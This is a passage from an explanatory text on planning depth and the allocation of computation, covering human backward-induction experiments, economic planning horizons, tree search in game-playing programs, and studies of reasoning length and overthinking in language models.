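Fairness alone doesn't explain the offers, since people should then have offered the computer about $1.25 from the start. Replacing the person with a computer lowered the average offer by only 27 cents, while the lesson lowered it by a further 62 cents. People's looking patterns also came close to backward induction after the lesson, though the lesson hadn't taught them how to search.

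These two reductions don't cleanly separate the effects of fairness and foresight. People who knew that the computer would play the equilibrium also had less reason to fear an unexpected refusal, so the 27 cents may reflect more than fairness. The lesson may also have led people to think the experimenters wanted low offers. The working-paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* attributes most of the departure from equilibrium to limited computation and some to fairness, but Crawford attributes about half to cognitive limits and half to revenge motives. The exact shares are uncertain, but fairness can't easily explain why a lesson in backward induction changed offers to a computer so much.

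When trained people bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. A trained bargainer may offer more than the equilibrium to be fair, or because an untrained opponent might refuse a lower offer, as Ben did.

Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, found that people made substantial mistakes even in an experiment where they had to predict only their own future actions.

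Large prizes don't eliminate short foresight either. In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of five. Each may spin a second time and add the two numbers, and whoever comes closest to 100 without going over reaches a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. The first contestant should spin again on anything below 70, but many stopped at 60 or 65. A score of 60 is high enough to stop when one opponent is left, but the first contestant still has two to beat. In recent seasons, stopping at 60 lowered the first contestant's expected winnings by about $1,189.

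Second contestants erred in both directions about equally, which is evidence against another explanation for stopping early, that contestants hated the thought of knocking themselves out. That would have made second contestants too cautious as well. In the best-fitting model, about 41 per cent of contestants considered only the next opponent. Across four periods of the data, the estimate fell from 65 per cent in the earliest to 18 per cent in the latest. Viewers had decades to learn the game from television, so short foresight may last longer in situations that people seldom see.

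### Choosing how far to reason about an opponent

Most level-k models take a player's level as given. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, derive it from the costs and benefits of reasoning. A player takes step k only if

v(k) ≥ c(k)

where v(k) is the value of the step, which depends on the game's payoffs, and c(k) is its cost, which depends on how well the player understands this kind of game. The player stops at the first step that isn't worth its cost. This resembles the one-step rule for choosing computations, and a player may likewise stop too early if a later step would have been worth much more.

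Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses exactly one less than the opponent gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and players who choose the same number get 10 extra each. Someone who expects the opponent to choose 20 should choose 19, someone who expects 19 should choose 18, and so on.

At each step, choosing one number lower than the opponent instead of matching them gains 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 tokens. Raising the bonus from 20 to 80 increases the gain to 69. Suppose a player starts from 20 and successive steps of reasoning take effort worth 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 tokens. The player takes two steps and chooses 18 with the small bonus, but takes five steps and chooses 15 with the large one. A player with a fixed level of reasoning would choose the same number in both cases, because raising the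 bonus doesn't change the best reply to any number.

The player's choice also depends on what they expect the opponent to do. If the player can take five steps but expects the opponent to stop at 18, the best choice is 17. Low-level choices may therefore reflect a low opinion of the opponent instead of a limit on the player's own reasoning.

In the experiments, students chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger. The researchers also divided them into more and less sophisticated groups by degree subject or test results. The more sophisticated students chose higher numbers against the other group than against each other. The less sophisticated students changed their choices little, as the model predicts for people who have already reached their own limit. Other treatments varied what players believed about their opponents' beliefs, and these results also supported the model.

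The effect of the bonus is hard to interpret because both players can win it. A player may choose a lower number because they have thought harder, or only because they expect their opponent to. The model allows for both, so a lower number isn't a direct measure of extra reasoning.

### Planning horizons in the economy

Standard models of monetary policy assume that households and firms plan for an unlimited future and correctly foresee how the whole economy will respond to a policy. In *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, Woodford (2018) drops this assumption. People in his model plan a limited number of periods ahead and use values learned from experience to evaluate the situation they expect to be in at the end, much as chess and Go programs do.

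People in the model also must forecast what others will do. Someone who plans eight quarters ahead assumes that everyone else's plans end on the same date, so four quarters from now the others will look only four quarters ahead. Anna made a similar assumption when she looked two rounds ahead and treated round 2 as the end for Ben too.

Suppose a central bank promises to cut interest rates two years from now. In the standard models, everyone takes the promise into account today, along with everyone else's response to it. But suppose instead that all households plan for the current quarter, and the share planning ahead falls by 25 per cent with each further quarter. Then only 0.75^8, or about 10 per cent, look far enough ahead to include the cut in their plans, so the promise has a much weaker effect today.

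Short horizons also change the effect of government payments. Households may save all of a transfer if they foresee the taxes needed to pay for it, but they will spend some of it if they don't look that far ahead. The "neo-Fisherian" prediction is that holding interest rates low for a long time will lower inflation. Woodford argues that it depends on assuming perfect foresight where that assumption is unreliable.

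Economists who fitted a model of this kind to aggregate data estimated that most households and firms plan less than two years ahead. They inferred this from the economy's sluggish movements, since aggregate data don't record anyone's plans. Other models explain the same movements by people's spending habits or by firms that link their prices to past inflation. A weak response to a promised rate cut could also mean that people don't believe the central bank, or that they foresee the cut but not how others will respond to it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need evidence on individuals' expectations as well as on total spending and prices.

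Even if the estimate is right, people may still take account of some things more than two years away. For example, a household that plans only a year ahead may save for retirement if it has learned from experience that savings are valuable. Short horizons matter more when a policy is new, because the values people have learned don't yet reflect its later effects.

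## How artificial agents allocate planning

Researchers usually have to infer how much a person plans, but they can count the steps a program takes and check what makes it take another. Some artificial agents estimate whether a further step is worth the time and computation, while many use up a budget their designers set in advance.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs improved greatly after 2006 thanks to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a decision tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

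1. Start from the present situation and follow promising actions down the tree until you reach one that the search hasn't tried.
2. Try that action and add the resulting situation to the tree.
3. Estimate how good this situation is. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won.
4. Pass the estimate back up the path, updating the average result and the number of visits for every action along it.

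After the last simulation, the program typically plays the action it has visited most. The first step needs a definition of "promising". The usual rule, called UCT, comes from Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. In one common form it follows the action with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation and n is the number that tried this action. The bonus grows for actions that the search neglects, so it returns to them now and then.

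DeepMind's program AlphaZero replaced random play with a neural network. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, AlphaZero combines the network with tree search and a perfect simulator of the game's rules. The network estimates the chance of winning from a position, which serves as the heuristic evaluation, and gives each move a probability P of being the right one. In simplified form, the search then follows the highest value of

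average result + P × √N / (1 + n)

Suppose a traveller's planning program has simulated two routes 100 times in all, and the network thinks the coast is very probably better.

| Route | Simulations | Average result | P | UCT score | Score with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 80 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Mountain | 20 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.45 |

UCT would simulate the mountain next, because it has had few simulations. Guided by the network, the program keeps simulating the coast instead. During training, the network learns to predict the moves that the search ranks highest, so the next search starts from better guesses. A later program, MuZero, also learns its own world model, which predicts rewards and values but not what the screen will look like.

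These scores control where each simulation goes. They don't control how many simulations the program runs, which its designers usually fix.

### Simulated moves are not real ones

UCT comes from research on *bandit problems*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns or loses money and also gives the gambler information about the machine. Hay and colleagues point out that a simulation gives only information. Simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

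A rule made for gamblers therefore allocates simulations badly. If the coast keeps averaging 0.6 and the mountain 0.4, UCT gives the mountain only about 3 per cent of the first 10,000 simulations. That suits a gambler, who loses money on the worse machine. A planner that only has to identify the better route should divide its simulations more evenly. Bandit rules also have no stopping point, since they are designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

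Hay and colleagues replaced UCT at the root of the tree with a rule based on the value of computation. If the leading action averages A, and a rival averages B after n simulations, the benefit of simulating the rival again is at most

2 × (1 − A)/n × exp[−1.37 × (A − B)² × n]

per simulation. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, this limit is about 0.013 after 20 simulations of the rival, but less than a ten-millionth after 200. There is a similar limit for the leader. When no action's limit exceeds a cost c, the program stops and saves its remaining simulations for later moves.

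The rule was tested in a modified version of the Go program Pachi on a nine-by-nine board. With c set at one millionth, the modified program won up to 64 per cent of its games against the UCT version, which kept its own rule of thumb for stopping. The advantage was greatest at 10,000 simulations per move. With far fewer simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, the saved simulations added little later on.

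This program weighs the benefit of a simulation against its opportunity cost, which is what the same simulation could add on a later move. Hay and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could estimate that cost accurately, so they chose its value, c, by trying several. They also kept UCT below the root because they had nothing better to propose there.

### How much search a trained agent needs

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested parts of MuZero separately to find out what its search contributed. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on the small board. They fixed the number of simulations per move for each task, from 10 in a simple maze game to 150 in Go. The table gives the median score on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero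 gets 100.

| How the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all, with one step of look-ahead in learning | 46.7 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Only to produce the examples it learns from | 68.5 |
| For both of these purposes | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. In most tasks the depth of the training search mattered little, and a limit of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

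More search could also lower scores. When trained agents used 625 simulations per move, their median score was 4.7 points lower than with their usual number. Errors in the learned world model may explain part of this drop, but giving the agents a perfect simulator raised the median by only about two points. Even with that simulator, breadth-first search performed very badly. It examines moves that the trained agent would rarely make, and the network is bad at evaluating the situations they lead to.

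A later study, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), removed the network's guidance about moves but kept the learned world model. Search then failed completely in a moon-landing task and the Atari game Breakout. Besides saving time, the guidance may therefore keep the search in situations that the world model predicts well.

These agents date from 2020, and each learned a single task whose state was mostly visible. Within those limits, the results show why a fixed planning budget can be wasteful. Once training has stored the results of many searches in the network, another search often changes little.

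### Learning when to compute

An agent can also learn how much to compute. In 2016 Alex Graves trained networks that chose how many internal steps to take before answering, with a small penalty for each step. A year later, Jessica Hamrick and others built a *metacontroller* for a simulated spaceship that had to reach a target by firing its engine once among the planets. Before each launch, the metacontroller chose whether to run another simulation and which of several world models to use. Training penalized each simulation, and the metacontroller learned to simulate more in harder scenes. This is the metalevel problem with an explicit penalty for computation, approached by trial and error instead of calculation.

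In *DeepJEPA*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the world model vary how much computation it uses for each simulated step. In most of their tasks, the planner simulates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that are predicted to end closest to a goal, samples new sequences like those, and repeats this 30 times. Ordinarily, every simulated step gets the same amount of computation. In DeepJEPA, the network can take up to four passes to refine its prediction of a step, and a small extra component determines after each pass whether to continue.

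The tasks involved reaching with a simulated arm, moving one to three cubes, and pushing a T-shaped block. The table shows how often the planner succeeded.

| Task | Always one pass | Always four passes | Best fixed number | DeepJEPA | DeepJEPA's average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 84.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| One cube | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Two cubes | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
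| Three cubes | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| Pushing | 10.7% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

Giving every step four passes never performed better than giving every step one. DeepJEPA used its extra passes where the physics was more complicated. In the pushing task, the share of steps with more than one pass rose from 1.2 per cent just before contact with the block to 9.0 per cent at contact, although the system was given no explicit information about contact.

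The gains in success are small, though. In the reaching, two-cube and three-cube tasks, they amount to between two and five extra successes in 150 attempts. Jin and colleagues also picked the best of five stopping thresholds for each task after seeing the results. With three cubes, three of the other four thresholds did worse than always using one pass.

Jin and colleagues define the value of another pass in DeepJEPA by its effect on the task, but they train the stopping component to predict only whether the pass will make the imagined step more accurate. A more accurate step may not change the planner's decision. Suppose the worst sequence the planner keeps scores 3.0 and the best one it rejects scores 3.4, where lower is better. If another pass changes every score by less than 0.2, the planner keeps the same sequences and the pass has no benefit in that round. Jin and colleagues suggest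 that future systems could learn to predict changes in how the sequences rank instead.

### Language models that plan in writing

A language model can plan by writing out possibilities before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text a *reasoning trace* and measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used these traces to study how language models plan in four-in-a-row.

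Twenty-seven models played in a tournament, and complete reasoning traces were available for 14 of them, 9,696 traces in all. These 14 were versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, along with Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-120B, which counted as two models because it played at two effort settings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played, but their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the results may not hold for them.

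GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. Its trees had the same maximum depth as a human reader's for 98.6 per cent of the 140 traces checked. The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. People's fitted depth in this game is usually four to six moves, but researchers inferred that figure from people's choices, so the two measures may differ even for players who plan equally far ahead.

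Models that evaluated more first moves won more often. After Chen and colleagues controlled for this breadth, how far ahead a model searched no longer predicted winning. This result doesn't rule out a benefit from depth, because few of the models searched far ahead, and those that searched deeper also tended to search more broadly.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the deeper moves in a model's tree affected its choice by comparing two ways of predicting that choice. One scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked back by minimax. The other scored only the position after each first move, and it gave better predictions for every model they could analyse. When the two methods disagreed and one of them was right, the first-move method was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

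The minimax method may have been at a disadvantage, since a trace often mentions only a few of the opponent's replies. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model choose again.

| Paragraphs deleted, besides the final decision | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed other move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
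| Only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The written reasoning affected the choice, but deleting its deeper part hardly mattered. When Chen and colleagues restored the deeper analysis, the figures in the last row fell by at most 2.1 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the models don't need the deeper analysis in front of them when they choose, but weaker evidence that the analysis never influenced them. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may still include a judgment, such as that the move is strong, which the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper analysis doesn't remove that judgment. A stricter test would stop the model from writing the deeper analysis at all.

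If the deeper moves really have no influence, the tokens used on them are wasted. Chen and colleagues suggest that this waste can persist because the models are under no pressure to save effort. They also mention that ignoring distant moves may be sensible if the models lose track of the board, as it may be for any planner with an unreliable world model.

### When long attempts fail

Problems that take people longer also tend to take language models longer, but this doesn't show that people and models persist for the same reasons. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) used existing data on people and six reasoning models to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

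In visual puzzles that involve working out a pattern and completing a grid, successful human attempts took about 27 per cent longer than failed ones. Some people gave up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts, by contrast, had reasoning traces about 26 per cent longer than those of successful attempts. The failed traces also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang controlled for length.

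The estimated differences were in the same direction in a test of intuitive reasoning, although the human difference was not statistically reliable. In a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Each model made only five to eight errors in that task, so the results are uncertain. Each model also tried each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same problem and provides little evidence about when a single model should have stopped.

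Thinking longer about a problem can make sense even when the attempt will probably fail. Suppose another thousand tokens would solve one in ten of the problems a model has not yet solved. Nine in ten of the longer attempts will still fail, but the extra thought is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than ten times the cost of a thousand tokens.

Wang therefore proposes an experiment to measure the benefit of longer reasoning directly. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, with a randomly assigned token budget each time. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the long traces on failed attempts could be part of a good policy. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra reasoning would be wasted.

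### Overthinking

Researchers studying *overthinking* look for the point where more reasoning stops improving accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked six models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. On average, 41 to 74 per cent of a model's reasoning came after its accuracy had peaked. By the end, accuracy had fallen 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points from that peak. Most later steps changed nothing, but those that had an effect were more likely than earlier ones to do harm.

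These figures probably overstate how much a better stopping rule could help. Researchers find the peak afterwards by comparing many points, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. A model has to decide whether to stop without knowing what comes next. Redundancy also varied a lot between attempts by the same model at the same question, so no fixed length would be right for all of them.

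Models can also stop too soon. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they tend to write far too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study of "underthinking", in which models kept abandoning lines of reasoning before finishing them. The models used 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched approach far more often. A model can thus produce a long trace without thinking enough about any one idea. The comparison doesn't show that length caused the errors, since harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

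### Training agents to plan when it helps

An agent that acts many times has to decide at each step whether to make a new plan or follow the one it has. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied this in a graph that the agent could see only part of and in Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. They first had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, write a plan at fixed intervals. In both environments, it did best when it planned at an intermediate interval rather than at every step or never.

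The extra tokens used by planning at every step can't explain the lower scores, because the scoring didn't penalise token use and the game waited while the model wrote. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes behaviour unstable. In the graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the large model had planned at varying intervals. It then practised by trial and error, with a reward equal to its game score minus a penalty for the tokens in its plans. It learned faster and achieved more than a model trained the same way on the same actions but without plans. Without the imitation stage, however, an agent that learned to plan did worse than one that never planned.

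The trained model also scored slightly higher than the large one, 0.387 to 0.379, while writing 85 per cent fewer tokens. Only the trained model had practised the game, so this comparison is better evidence about training than about planning.

This agent weighs the benefit of planning against a penalty during training, as the spaceship's metacontroller did. It never calculates the value of a plan while playing. Raising the penalty made it plan less without lowering its score much, possibly because some of the planning had become habit.

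Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a similar method for single questions, which Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

ln P(answer with the reasoning) − ln P(answer without it) − γ × tokens

where P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer and γ is the charge per token. If γ is 0.001 and reasoning raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, it is worth up to 588 tokens. If the probability was already 0.95 and rises to 0.99, it is worth only 41. Models trained in this way learned to write less about easier problems.

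The formula is close to a value of computation, but like the weather forecaster's score discussed earlier, it leaves out the stakes. Reasoning about the dose of a medicine earns the same reward as reasoning about a quiz question if it changes the probabilities by the same amount.

### How current systems set reasoning effort

Customers can now influence how much reasoning commercial models do. OpenAI's guide for developers lists effort levels from "none" to "max", although not every model accepts all of them. Within a level, the models use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, which decides on each request whether to reason at all. The effort level affects how readily and how deeply it reasons. At "low" it skips reasoning for simple tasks, and at "max" the length of its reasoning is unconstrained.

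Both companies also offer a hard cap on the total number of tokens, including the answer, which works like the traveller's limit of nine checks. A lower effort level instead seems to raise the expected benefit needed for a model to reason further, so the model can still use more tokens on a problem where reasoning looks useful. Anthropic calls the level "soft guidance" and doesn't promise any particular number of tokens.

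The analogy with a price is limited because neither document states what a level is worth in money, time or accuracy. Both describe how the companies intend the models to behave, but neither includes tests of whether the models reason most where reasoning helps most. The research on overthinking gives reason to doubt that they do, at least for the models it covered.

Customers therefore do much of the weighing, since they have more information than the model about how much a mistake or a delay would harm them. OpenAI advises using the second-highest level, "xhigh", only when a customer's tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and expense. Anthropic likewise recommends comparing answer quality, token use and delay on a sample of real requests. If a model reaches the cap before it finishes, the customer can raise the cap or lower the effort. The right choice depends on whether the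 answer needed the reasoning, and the customer may have to try both to find out.
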